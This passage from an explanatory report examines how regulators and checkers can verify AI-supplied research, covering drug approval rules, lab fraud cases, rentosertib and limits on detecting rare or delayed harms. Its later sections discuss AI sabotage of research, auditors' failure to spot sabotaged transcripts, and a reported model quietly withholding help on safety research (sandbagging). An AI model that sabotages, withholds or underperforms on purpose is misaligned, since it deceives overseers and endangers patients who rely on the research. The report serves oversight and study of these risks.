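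Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, conceded early on that a person could analyse the diffraction data better than the software had, VentureBeat reported. The formal correction followed in January 2026, according to Helix (2026). Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain in *Author Correction* that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. After reanalysing the diffraction patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive.

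The correction settles the question of novelty largely in the critics' favour. It does not fully settle what the A-Lab made, since Leeman and colleagues believed that the software had misidentified the vast majority of the products. Peer reviewers assessed the new analysis, but it used the same X-ray patterns, so it cannot recover distinctions that the X-rays did not record. A different measurement could reveal them, such as neutron diffraction, which depends on atomic nuclei instead of electrons.

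The dispute could have arisen without anyone being dishonest. The same platform made the samples, measured them and assessed its own success, and its initial assessments of many compounds were more favourable than the evidence justified.

### A working compound with the wrong explanation

Even a perfect replication of C-17's effect wouldn't show that the compound works by blocking protein Q. The same problem arose with FutureHouse's AI system Robin, which suggested treating dry age-related macular degeneration, a condition that damages central vision, by helping cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. Thakur reports that the compound Y-27632 increased the activity of *ABCA1*, a gene that helps cells export fats. Ripasudil, a drug that Robin proposed later, did too. This might help explain how the drugs work, but the gene's activity could also have risen as a side effect. A more direct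 test would be to remove *ABCA1* from the cells and check whether the drugs still help them clear debris.

A laboratory could distinguish between the explanations for C-17 with three experiments. It could count the living cells, remove protein Q, and replace Q with a version that still works but that C-17 cannot attach to. The table shows the results expected under each explanation.

| Experiment with C-17 | If it works by blocking Q | If it works through another protein | If it poisons the cells |
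|---|---|---|---|
| Count living cells after treatment | Little change | Little change | Fewer living cells |
| Treat cells that lack Q | Little or no further drop in collagen | Usually a further drop | A further drop |
| Treat cells with the altered Q | Little or no drop | A drop of about 40% | A drop of about 40% |

Removing Q is the simplest genetic test, but the result can be misleading. If cells without Q already make as little collagen as they can, C-17 will have no further effect even if it works through another protein. Cells with the altered Q avoid this problem because they still make a normal amount of collagen. A smaller drop, such as 15% instead of 40%, would suggest that C-17 acts partly through Q and partly in some other way.

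These experiments are informative because each one changes a single thing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that an agent that changes its method, its dataset and a setting at once has observed a difference without testing its hypothesis. The survey also finds that current systems fail to check for many flaws in their own experimental designs. The checker should therefore design the test of a mechanism, particularly since interpretations were the weakest part of the reports by the AI system Kosmos.

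Even if C-17 works, doctors who believe the wrong explanation of how it works may give it to the wrong patients, such as those with the most protein Q, and watch for the wrong side effects. A checker can reasonably accept that C-17 lowers collagen and reject the explanation that came with it.

### Choosing claims at random

Most checkers don't have the resources to repeat every experiment an AI system reports, but they can test a random sample of its claims, as in the audit of C-17's spreadsheet. If 5% of the claims are bad and a test reliably exposes any bad claim, testing 59 claims gives the checker just over a 95% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>59</sup>) of finding at least one bad claim, however large the batch. If only 1% are bad, the checker needs 299 tests for a 95% chance.

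Laboratory tests are less reliable than this calculation assumes. If repeating an experiment exposes a bad claim only half the time, perhaps because the repeat shares a flaw with the original, the checker needs 119 tests instead of 59. Sound claims can also fail by chance. Of 59 claims, about 3 would be bad and 56 sound, and if a fifth of the sound ones failed, the checker would get about 11 false alarms. Repeating each failed test once would reduce the false alarms to about two.

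A source shouldn't be able to predict which claims will be tested if the checker picks them at random after receiving the whole list, but practical limits can make the choice predictable. The cancer project completed only 26% of the experiments it had planned. SCORE chose papers at random, but then attempted only the replications for which it could find willing researchers and resources. If a checker draws 59 claims and drops those that would take a year or need a rare strain of mouse to test, a source can guess that such claims won't be tested. The checker should either pay to test every claim it draws or report the dropped ones as unchecked, and it shouldn't let the source withdraw claims after the draw.

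Even if 59 claims drawn at random from a batch of 1,000 all pass their tests, dozens of the others could still be bad. If patients will depend on claim C-17, the checker should test it whether or not it is drawn.

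## How drug regulators handle evidence from an interested party

Before doctors can prescribe C-17, a regulator has to decide whether the evidence for it is good enough. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes that decision. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviews the evidence and advises the European Commission. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the company that wants to sell the drug, or from laboratories and hospitals that it pays, so regulators have decades of experience with a source that profits from a favourable decision. They wrote their rules for companies, but most would apply in the same way to a compound that an AI system proposed.

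### Evidence hierarchies

Medical researchers rank study designs by how well they guard against bias. In a typical evidence hierarchy, reasoning from a mechanism is at the bottom, followed by laboratory and animal experiments, observational studies, randomised trials and, at the top, systematic reviews of all the trials on a question. The argument that C-17 should help patients because it blocks protein Q is reasoning from a mechanism, so it ranks lowest however detailed it is.

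Mechanistic reasoning ranks low because it has misled doctors badly. In the 1980s they gave drugs such as flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack, because irregular heartbeats often precede sudden death and these drugs suppress them. A randomised trial then compared flecainide and a similar drug with a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, as predicted, but also caused fatal ones.

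Observational studies can give the wrong answer even with thousands of patients, because people who take a treatment differ from people who don't. In such studies, women who took hormones after the menopause had much less heart disease than other women, but they also tended to be healthier and wealthier to begin with. When a trial assigned about 16,600 women at random to hormones or a placebo, the hormone group had about 29% more heart disease. Randomisation works because a woman's health and wealth don't affect which group she is put in.

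GRADE, a rating system that many guideline writers use, is more flexible than a fixed ranking of study types. It rates the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, conflicting results, indirect evidence (such as the wrong kind of patient), imprecise estimates or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if higher doses have larger effects, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect.

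All of these ratings assume that the data are real. Suppose an honest trial of C-17 follows 300 patients for a year, measures lung capacity instead of survival, and produces an estimate too uncertain to rule out no effect. Reviewers might lower its rating once for indirect evidence and once for imprecision, and call the certainty low. Now suppose an AI system invents a trial with 3,000 patients, no missing data, a narrow confidence interval and deaths as the main outcome. Reviewers who took the report at face value would rate the certainty as high. Checklists such as INSPECT-SR are meant to help reviewers spot such trials, but a reviewer who has only the published report can check little, while a regulator can demand much more information.

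### What US rules add

Companies must test a drug on a few people before they test it on many. Laboratory and animal studies come first, partly to find a safe starting dose. Suppose rats tolerate 62 milligrams of C-17 per kilogram of body weight. A standard FDA conversion divides this by 6.2 to allow for the difference in body size, which gives 10 milligrams per kilogram. A tenfold safety margin then reduces the first human dose to 1 milligram per kilogram. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, who receive gradually increasing doses. Phase 2 involves up to a few hundred patients, and Phase 3 several hundred to several thousand.

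Staged exposure limits the damage from a false claim of safety, because a drug that quickly poisons people will do so while only a few people are taking it. But doctors also have to wait between volunteers to see whether each one reacts. In London in March 2006, six men received an antibody called TGN1412 in quick succession, at one five-hundredth of the dose animals had tolerated, and all six became critically ill. If the doctors had treated one man and waited a day, the other five would not have been harmed.

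Randomisation and blinding guard against a false claim of benefit. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) explains that a trial has to separate the drug's effect from natural changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. Blinding can fail even if nobody reveals who is taking the drug, because an obvious side effect can let patients guess that they are on it, and they may then try harder on a test such as how far they can walk in six minutes. The FDA gives this as an example of a randomised, double-blind trial that might not count as evidence.

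A protocol fixed in advance prevents a company from running many analyses and reporting the best one. In 2000 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a trial in which the painkiller celecoxib appeared to cause fewer serious ulcers than older drugs. The article covered six months of treatment, although the protocol called for a longer follow-up. The FDA had the full results, in which the advantage had largely disappeared. The six-month data were genuine, but readers could not have learned about the later results from the article.

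The FDA also asks for the individual participant data and repeats the main analyses itself. This catches wrong calculations, unexplained exclusions and conclusions that depend on one convenient assumption about missing patients. European regulators have mostly relied on companies' analyses, though the EMA began a pilot project in 2022 to examine raw trial data. But reanalysis, like rerunning C-17's script, can't detect invented patients.

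Record-keeping rules and inspections target fabrication more directly. The FDA introduced its good laboratory practice rules for animal safety studies in 1978, after finding that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the country's largest testing companies, had falsified studies of drugs and pesticides. A jury convicted three of the company's former executives in 1983. Laboratories must now keep their raw data and tissue samples, and each must have a quality unit independent of the person running the study.

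Good clinical practice rules place similar duties on the hospitals and doctors who run trials. Inspectors can visit a hospital and compare its original records with what the company submitted. They can't visit every hospital, and a small random sample would probably miss a single dishonest one, so they do better to choose hospitals with unusually good results or unusually many patients.

FDA inspectors discovered fraud in a safety trial of the antibiotic Ketek, which had more than 24,000 patients. In 2002 they visited the doctor who had enrolled the most patients, over 400, and found evidence that she had fabricated data. She later went to prison. But when the FDA presented the trial to its outside advisers in January 2003, it didn't tell them about the problems before they voted on the drug. The FDA eventually disregarded the trial and approved Ketek in 2004, relying partly on reports of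 side effects from other countries. By mid-2006 there had been 12 reports of acute liver failure, four of them fatal, and in 2007 the FDA withdrew approval for two of the drug's three uses.

Surveillance continues after approval, when companies have to report side effects, including harms too rare or too slow for a trial to detect.

### Failures at contract laboratories

Companies often hire contract laboratories to run their studies, so one unreliable laboratory can undermine the evidence for hundreds of drugs. The worst recent cases involve generic drugs, which are copies of existing medicines. To get a generic approved, a company normally gives it and the original to healthy volunteers and measures the drug levels in their blood. The average levels from the two products must be close enough that the 90% confidence interval for their ratio falls between 80% and 125%.

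In May 2014 French inspectors visited GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad, India, and found that staff had manipulated volunteers' electrocardiograms, apparently for at least five years. The electrocardiograms were not used to compare the drugs, but European regulators concluded that they could no longer trust the site's other data. In January 2015 the EMA recommended suspending around 700 forms and strengths of medicines. More than 300 others stayed on the market because there was enough evidence from other sources.

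A Spanish inspection of Synapse Labs in Pune, India, led to a similar decision. Inspectors found irregularities in the study data, along with inadequate documents and computer systems. In December 2023, the EMA recommended suspending most of the more than 400 medicines it had reviewed that Synapse had tested, and it confirmed that recommendation in March 2024. In June 2024, the FDA told companies to repeat their Synapse studies at other laboratories. The EMA found no evidence in either case that the drugs had harmed patients or failed to work.

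The Synapse and GVK cases show how a checker can respond when it stops trusting a source. Regulators discarded each laboratory's data, rather than trying to work out which of the remaining results were honest, and asked whether the independent evidence was enough on its own. That is a sensible rule for AI-supplied results too, but it may be harder to apply. If hundreds of companies used the same AI system to analyse their trials, a regulator that lost confidence in it would have to identify every study that had used it, as with a very large contract laboratory.

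### One trial or two

US law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. The law defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug has its claimed effect. Congress introduced the requirement in 1962, and the FDA generally took the plural "investigations" to mean at least two trials, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter on drug safety. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence.

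The FDA's review of pirfenidone, an earlier drug for pulmonary fibrosis, shows that requiring another trial can strengthen the evidence but delay an effective treatment. The drug's maker ran two similar trials. The drug slowed the loss of lung capacity in one, but the other missed its main goal. In 2010 the FDA asked for another trial, which succeeded, and the agency approved pirfenidone in October 2014. The extra evidence was worth having, but American patients waited years for a working drug that European patients had been able to get since 2011.

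On 18 February 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and a senior colleague, Vinay Prasad, announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial with confirmatory evidence would be the new default. BioSpace's *It's Official* reports that they called the two-trial standard a "dogma" but conceded that it has a strong theoretical basis for reducing false positives. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials criticised how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

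In practice, the FDA had been accepting fewer studies per approval for years. Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that, among new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024, the most common number of supporting studies fell to one in 2017 and the share of industry-sponsored studies rose. An earlier study, *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, had already found that approvals in 2015–2017 rested on fewer main trials than those in 1995–1997.

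The policy is not yet final. The FDA published its draft guidance in June 2026, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) says it turns what had been the exception into the main approach. Comments closed on 22 September, according to Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). The FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which runs to 20 October, still lists it as a draft. Makary and Prasad have both left their posts, and in November the Trump administration withdrew its nominee for commissioner, as RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports. The next commissioner could change the policy again.

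### What a single trial has to show

Under the June draft, the FDA generally expects a single trial to be either supported by strong confirmatory evidence or "highly persuasive". Strong confirmatory evidence would normally come from other well-controlled trials, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. A highly persuasive trial should include a broad range of patients at several sites, with enough of them in the US if the trial covers several countries. It should measure something that clearly matters, such as deaths or irreversible illness, and have very little missing data. The result should also hold up across secondary outcomes, different groups of patients and reasonable changes to the analysis.

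The usual statistical threshold may be too lenient for a single trial. The FDA points out that the risk of a false conclusion depends partly on how likely it was, before the trial, that the drug works. If trials have 90% power and a 2.5% false-positive rate, fewer than 3% of the drugs that pass are ineffective when half of those tested work, but 20% are ineffective when only one in ten works. The agency may therefore ask for a stricter threshold when the disease or the drug's mechanism is poorly understood.

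That rule is sound, but it gives a dishonest source another way to influence the decision. The estimate made before the trial depends on laboratory studies, animal experiments and an account of the mechanism, and an AI system may have supplied all three. If regulators believe a false account of how C-17 works, they may accept weaker evidence from the trial. A cautious regulator would choose the threshold using only evidence that independent researchers had confirmed.

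A second trial protects against chance and against flaws that the two trials don't share, so the FDA notes that two different trials may be more persuasive than two identical ones. Whether the trials are different or identical, a second one does little to protect against a company willing to invent data, since the same company would normally run both. Still, anyone trying to corrupt the evidence would have to alter two sets of hospital records instead of one.

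The draft also sometimes allows a drug's mechanism to serve as confirmatory evidence, but only where the FDA decides to be flexible, for instance with a rare and deadly disease. Scientists should understand the disease well, and the drug should directly target its main cause, as when a drug corrects the single faulty gene that causes a disease. Pulmonary fibrosis is very different, so the claim that C-17 blocks protein Q shouldn't qualify.

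Evidence of how a treatment works can count for more when the treatment is designed for one patient or a few. *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes a framework the FDA proposed for such therapies in February 2026. The framework covers gene editing and RNA-based drugs for genetic diseases with a known cause. An outside laboratory can sequence a patient's DNA to see whether the treatment corrected the mutation, which is a far more direct check than anyone could make of C-17's supposed mechanism. But with so few patients, there won't be a large randomised trial to expose a mistake.

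### The FDA's draft on AI models

AI can also influence a drug's approval after the discovery stage, for example by selecting patients for a trial or predicting side effects. The FDA's drug centre has received more than 800 submissions with AI components since 2016, according to a former official cited in RAPS's *Experts call on FDA to provide greater clarity*. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on such uses of AI, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*.

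The draft sets out seven steps. The company defines the question that the model will help answer. It describes the context of use, meaning exactly what the model will do and what other evidence will count. It then assesses the risk, plans how to test the model, carries out the plan, and documents the results along with any departures from the plan. The last step is to decide whether the model is good enough for that use, since a model that is acceptable for one purpose might not be for another.

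Risk depends on how much the answer relies on the model (its influence) and how much harm a wrong answer could do (the consequence). It is roughly the product of the two, though the FDA uses a grid of ratings instead of a formula. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of staying in hospital for 24 hours. Both factors are high, so the risk is high. In the other example, a model checks whether vials contain the right volume of an injectable drug. A mistake could still be serious, but the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the risk is medium.

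Under the draft, relying on an AI prediction about C-17 is less risky when there is independent evidence. The risk would be high if the company used a prediction of liver safety as its reason not to test patients' blood. But the prediction would hardly affect anyone's safety if doctors tested every patient's liver regularly anyway. When a model falls short, the FDA's suggested remedies include adding other evidence, testing the model more rigorously, adding controls, changing the modelling approach and rejecting the proposed use.

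For high-risk models, the agency may ask for details of the training data, the model's design and its error rates. The test data should come from a source independent of the data used to develop the model, such as a different trial or health system. These checks are good for finding accidental errors but weaker against deliberate ones, because the company normally chooses the test data and writes the report.

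The draft leaves out drug discovery, which is mostly reasonable because C-17 would have to go through the same trials whether a chemist or an AI system had thought of it. The FDA also leaves out AI used for tasks such as drafting a submission, as long as it doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. That condition is very important because audits of AI research agents found many papers that reported real numbers from the wrong experiment. A trial report with that kind of error would be unreliable even if the trial was sound.

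The guidance was still a draft in late 2026, and the FDA's list of documents from January to October includes no final version. A related international guideline, on using computer models in drug development, became final in June. Searches for later versions may need the term "super intelligence", which the FDA (2026) explains it is using in place of "artificial intelligence" because of a presidential order.

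The FDA has also begun using AI in its own work. *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes a language model called Elsa that helps staff write and summarise reports, and plans for AI agents to support reviews and inspections. These tools could help reviewers get through more of the evidence. But if the tool that summarises an application is built on the same model as the system that wrote it, both may miss the same errors, and a dishonest source might be able to predict what the reviewer's tool tends to miss. A human reviewer should still check the original records for anything that could change the decision.

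### The European position

The EMA takes a similar risk-based approach in its 2024 reflection paper on AI. It asks companies to pay particular attention to uses that could harm patients or strongly influence a regulator's decision. For a main trial, the company should freeze the model before anyone sees the results, because letting it keep learning during the trial would amount to changing the analysis midway.

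Unlike the FDA's draft, the European paper covers drug discovery. The EMA generally considers discovery a low-risk use of AI, since a bad prediction mostly costs the company money. But if the AI's results become part of the evidence for approval, the company has to treat them like other evidence from before human trials. This closes a gap that the FDA's exclusion of discovery could leave. A company couldn't present C-17's mechanism as an idea from the discovery stage and later use it to support its application without showing where it came from.

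In March 2025 the European Medicines Agency issued a favourable opinion on AIM-NASH, an AI tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials for a type of fatty liver disease. A pathologist still reviews the tool's score, which guards against obvious mistakes, but a busy pathologist may come to accept most scores without much thought.

In January 2026 the two agencies also published ten shared principles for using AI in drug development, including a clear context of use and good documentation of data. RAPS's *DIA* reports that at a meeting that June, officials from both agencies said international collaboration influences their AI policies. The principles are broad and don't set a test that a dishonest system would have to pass.

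### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is a real drug candidate with a history much like C-17's. It is a candidate for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a form of the disease with no known cause. Insilico Medicine used one AI system, PandaOmics, to prioritise the protein TNIK as the target and another, Chemistry42, to generate and optimise a compound to block it, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*.

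The company then tested the drug in the usual way. Particle.news' *AI-Designed Rentosertib Improves Lung Function in Phase IIa IPF Trial* reports that the company's Phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China and randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested whether patients could tolerate the drug. Most side effects were mild or moderate, but several patients had liver injuries that doctors needed to monitor.

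The trial also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. The difference of about 119 millilitres is promising, since people with this disease often lose around 200 millilitres a year without treatment.

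But there were only 18 patients in the 60-milligram group and 17 in the placebo group. The published confidence intervals for the two groups imply that the difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −11 to 248 millilitres, so chance could explain it. The 60-milligram schedule also had the best result of the three, and picking the best result tends to exaggerate an effect. Diarrhoea and liver problems led some patients to stop treatment, and such side effects could have let others guess that they were taking the drug. This is more of a concern because the breathing test depends on effort.

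Insilico announced the start of Phase 3 in July 2026, and the first patient received a dose on 9 September. The trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks, with random assignment, a placebo and double blinding. Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026) calls the trial "surprisingly traditional". The company's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, told the publication that AI can produce a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but that afterwards "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

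Very little of an eventual approval would depend on trusting the AI systems, as the table shows.

| Claim | Where it came from | What a regulator would rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking TNIK reduces scarring | PandaOmics and later laboratory work | Possibly nothing, if patients clearly benefit |
| The molecule is safe enough to try in people | Chemistry42's design and the company's tests | Animal studies and Phase 1 |
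| It slows the loss of lung capacity | Phase 2a, tentatively | Phase 3, measured in hospitals |
| It does not cause too much liver damage | Still uncertain | Patients' blood tests and later surveillance |

Rentosertib could still be approved for slowing the disease if TNIK turned out to have nothing to do with scarring. If the drug did nothing for patients, the Phase 3 trial should show that even if PandaOmics was right about TNIK. The regulator would still have to trust Insilico, the hospitals and any contract laboratories, which is why the data and inspections matter so much.

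Approval in one country wouldn't guarantee approval in another. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reported in 2025 that Insilico would skip a larger Phase 2 trial and go straight to Phase 3 in China, with a separate study planned in the US. Under its June draft, the FDA would want evidence relevant to American patients. If Insilico offered only one trial, the agency would also have to decide what other evidence could confirm the result. The TNIK mechanism would be weak confirmation, because scientists do not know what causes IPF and because that part of the case began with an AI system's proposal.

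## Where deliberate sabotage could pass these checks

A regulator can judge the drug rentosertib without trusting the AI systems used to develop it. Researchers disagree about whether people could check the work of a far more capable AI in the same way.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on checking

In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute publishes, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that there is no "pivotal" AI output that people could check and then use safely. A pivotal output is one powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His argument has three premises. An AI much more capable than people considers options they never think of. Its outputs take effect in a world that people only partly understand, so reading an output doesn't reveal whether its effects will be good. And if people couldn't have produced the output themselves,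 it relies on knowledge they lack, so they can't work out everything it will do. Yudkowsky compares the checkers to people in the thirteenth century who could study every part of an air conditioner's design and still not understand why the air comes out cold.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that this was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. His main premise is that in almost every field of research, recognising good work is much easier than producing it. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea, and anyone with a new computer chip can run programs on it. Several of his examples depend on the checker having more than the result itself, such as the code, a clear explanation or an independent replication. He accepted that someone could build a chip that only looked useful, but thought this would be harder than building a useful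 one. He also thought that recognising a good argument against the fake would be easier than making the fake.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a later post by somebody who doubts that checking is so easy, gives this belief as a best guess at the main disagreement with Christiano. One objection in the post's discussion is that this intuition comes from a class of mathematical problems called NP. Computer scientists define that class by how easy its solutions are to check, so it can't show that solutions to other problems are easy to check. Other critics replied to Christiano that the hard part of many fields is knowing which questions to ask, and that his examples mostly involve people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. There is little evidence on deliberate deception, but it is discouraging. In November 2026, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues reported in *Auditors Struggle to Catch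 Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that human auditors did not do significantly better than chance at telling sabotaged research from honest research, while the best AI models did somewhat better.

A formal proof fits Christiano's view. Lean's kernel can check 17 million lines that nobody understands, because a theorem's truth doesn't depend on its effects in the world. An informal proof is less secure. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any flat map convinced mathematicians for 11 years before one of them found the flaw, which Kempe hadn't tried to hide. Even a valid formal proof is rarely enough to establish safety, since someone still has to show that its statement describes the real AI system or drug.

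A mechanism is harder to check. The three laboratory experiments proposed for C-17 test the known alternatives to blocking protein Q, but they may miss an explanation nobody has thought of, so the critics' point about knowing what to ask applies here.

How well a trial can check a drug depends on the claim. A trial can show that C-17 helps patients even if nobody knows why, just as a person in the thirteenth century could feel the cold air from an air conditioner. The claim that C-17 is harmless is closer to what worries Yudkowsky, because it covers every effect in every patient for years. The person enjoying the cold air wouldn't know that a refrigerant leak could poison the household.

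Yudkowsky attributes most of the danger to the lack of a second try, since a failed pivotal output would kill everyone. But a drug trial can start with a few volunteers and stop if they fall ill, so his conclusion doesn't apply to most science. A weaker form of his second premise does apply, because a trial reveals only the effects that somebody looks for, in the people who take part, for as long as it lasts.

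### Rare harm

If a drug harms a fraction *p* of patients, the chance that it harms none of *n* patients is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of liver failure is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of about 1 in 1,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons reporting operations without a death.

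The limit is much higher for small groups of patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups, so if only 60 of the 3,000 patients were over 80, the limit for them is 1 in 20. These figures are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero.

The FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009) explains that an application for a new drug typically covers 1,000 to 3,000 people, while most drugs withdrawn for liver damage caused death or a transplant in at most 1 in 10,000 users. At 1 in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 74% chance of seeing no cases. If a million people took the drug, about 100 of them would die or need a transplant.

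The best defence is to look for a milder sign of liver injury that appears more often. Injured liver cells leak enzymes into the blood, and a badly injured liver also fails to clear bilirubin, a waste product. When enzymes and bilirubin both rise without another explanation, roughly one patient in ten dies or needs a transplant. So if none of 3,000 patients shows this combination, the rate of severe injury is probably no more than 1 in 10,000.

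Trials of the blood-pressure drug dilevalol found two such patients among about 1,000. The FDA did not approve it, and a study in Portugal revealed a fatal liver injury. With another drug, tasosartan, a single case led to a request for data on many more patients, and development ended. A rule this cautious can deprive patients of a useful drug. It also covers only harm that produces the sign, and the FDA warns that drugs that damage mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy, may not produce it early on.

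For other rare harms, the checker needs more patients. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 patients, and that is enough only if the harm hardly ever happens without the drug. Suppose 1% of similar patients have a heart attack each year without C-17, and the drug raises this to 1.1%. A one-year trial would need about 163,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

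Few companies could run such a trial, so a regulator might release the drug gradually and follow the first 30,000 patients closely. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the drug would harm about three of them before the regulator had good evidence, compared with 100 if a million patients had taken it. But everyone else would have to wait for the drug, and the small increase in heart attacks would probably still go unnoticed.

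### Harm that comes late

In 1993 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health gave fialuridine, an experimental drug for hepatitis B, to 15 patients. For the first eight weeks the side effects were fairly mild, and the amount of virus in the patients' blood fell sharply. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), the side effects then worsened. After 13 weeks, a patient who had stopped taking the drug 17 days earlier went into hospital with a failing liver. The researchers halted the trial at once, but six more patients became severely ill over the next few weeks. Five of the seven died, and the other two had liver transplants.

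Each earlier warning had an innocent explanation. A previous trial had treated patients for only 28 days, and one man died four months after his treatment ended. He had also had his gall bladder removed, which made the cause of death hard to establish. *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells* says that four earlier trials identified no toxicity, but the Institute of Medicine concluded in hindsight that fialuridine had killed him.

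Liver enzymes had risen in some of the earlier patients too. In hepatitis B, the same rise often accompanies successful treatment, so the researchers had reason to see it as a good sign. They also believed that the body cleared half of the drug within one to four hours. A more sensitive test, ready only in June 1993, showed a slow final phase in which clearing half took 28 to 30 hours. With a four-hour half-life, less than 2% of a dose remains after a day, but in the slow phase, more than half of the remaining drug is still there a day later.

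Investigators disagreed about whether anybody could have prevented the deaths. BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994) reports that an NIH panel called them "an unavoidable accident", but the FDA had warned the researchers and companies about reporting and protocol violations that could have delayed a more cautious approach. The Institute of Medicine found no negligence. Either way, the early results looked excellent without anybody having falsified them, so a source that knew about a similar delayed harm could mislead a checker just by not mentioning it.

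The obvious defence is to follow patients for longer. For drugs that may alter DNA, as fialuridine does, the Institute of Medicine recommended at least six months. Longer follow-up delays every drug, including safe ones, and the cause of an illness becomes harder to identify as time passes. The Institute's own analysis suggested that six months of follow-up and estimates of expected deaths would probably not have stopped the 1993 trial.

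Gradual exposure did help, although partly by luck. Seven of the ten patients who had taken fialuridine for more than two months became severely ill. The other five patients had taken it for less than four weeks when the trial stopped, and *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* (Xu, Nishimura and colleagues, 2014) reports no evidence of toxicity in them.

Staggering the groups works reliably only if the gap between them is at least as long as the delay before the harm. If a new group starts every four weeks and the harm appears in week 13, four groups will already be taking the drug. Waiting 13 weeks between groups would expose only one group, but starting five groups would then take a year. No practical gap would protect patients from a cancer that appears ten years later.

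### Unmeasured outcomes and misleading comparisons

A trial can also miss a common, immediate harm if nobody records it. The flecainide trial would have missed the drug's harm if investigators had counted only irregular heartbeats. A source that chooses which outcomes its own trial measures can hide a harm by leaving it out, even if it reports every measured outcome truthfully.

The checker should therefore choose the outcomes before the trial starts. Broad outcomes, such as deaths from any cause and hospital stays, can reveal harms that nobody foresaw. But they are less sensitive, because a few extra deaths are hard to notice among the many that pulmonary fibrosis causes. More specific measurements require money and staff time, and they cover only the harms that somebody thought of.

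The choice of comparison can mislead too. In a trial published in 2000, about 0.4% of patients taking the painkiller rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking an older drug, naproxen. The manufacturer suggested that naproxen protected the heart. Because the trial had no placebo group, it couldn't show whether naproxen was preventing heart attacks or rofecoxib was causing them. A later trial found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events in patients taking rofecoxib as in those taking a placebo, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in 2004.

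A placebo isn't always the right comparison either. C-17 might preserve 60 millilitres of lung capacity a year compared with a placebo, while an existing drug preserves 100. The claim that C-17 works would be true, but patients who switched to it from the existing drug would be worse off. Adding a third group that takes the existing drug would reveal this, but the trial would need 50% more patients if the groups are equal in size.

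If the source has already seen the data, it can also pick a question for which the results look good. The checker can remove this advantage by choosing the question first and then collecting fresh data. That means paying for a new study, which will still miss any outcome it doesn't record.

### Better results withheld

An AI system could also sabotage research by withholding its best results. It might report compound C-17 and withhold a better one, or falsely report that it found nothing. Any results it did report could still be true and pass every check.

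There is some evidence of a related behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues cite a 2026 OpenAI report of a model withholding help with internal safety research without disclosing it. OpenAI also compared matched coding tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra completed fewer when they were framed as safety research. Most of the gap remained after excluding runs in which the model openly refused or said it meant to hold back.

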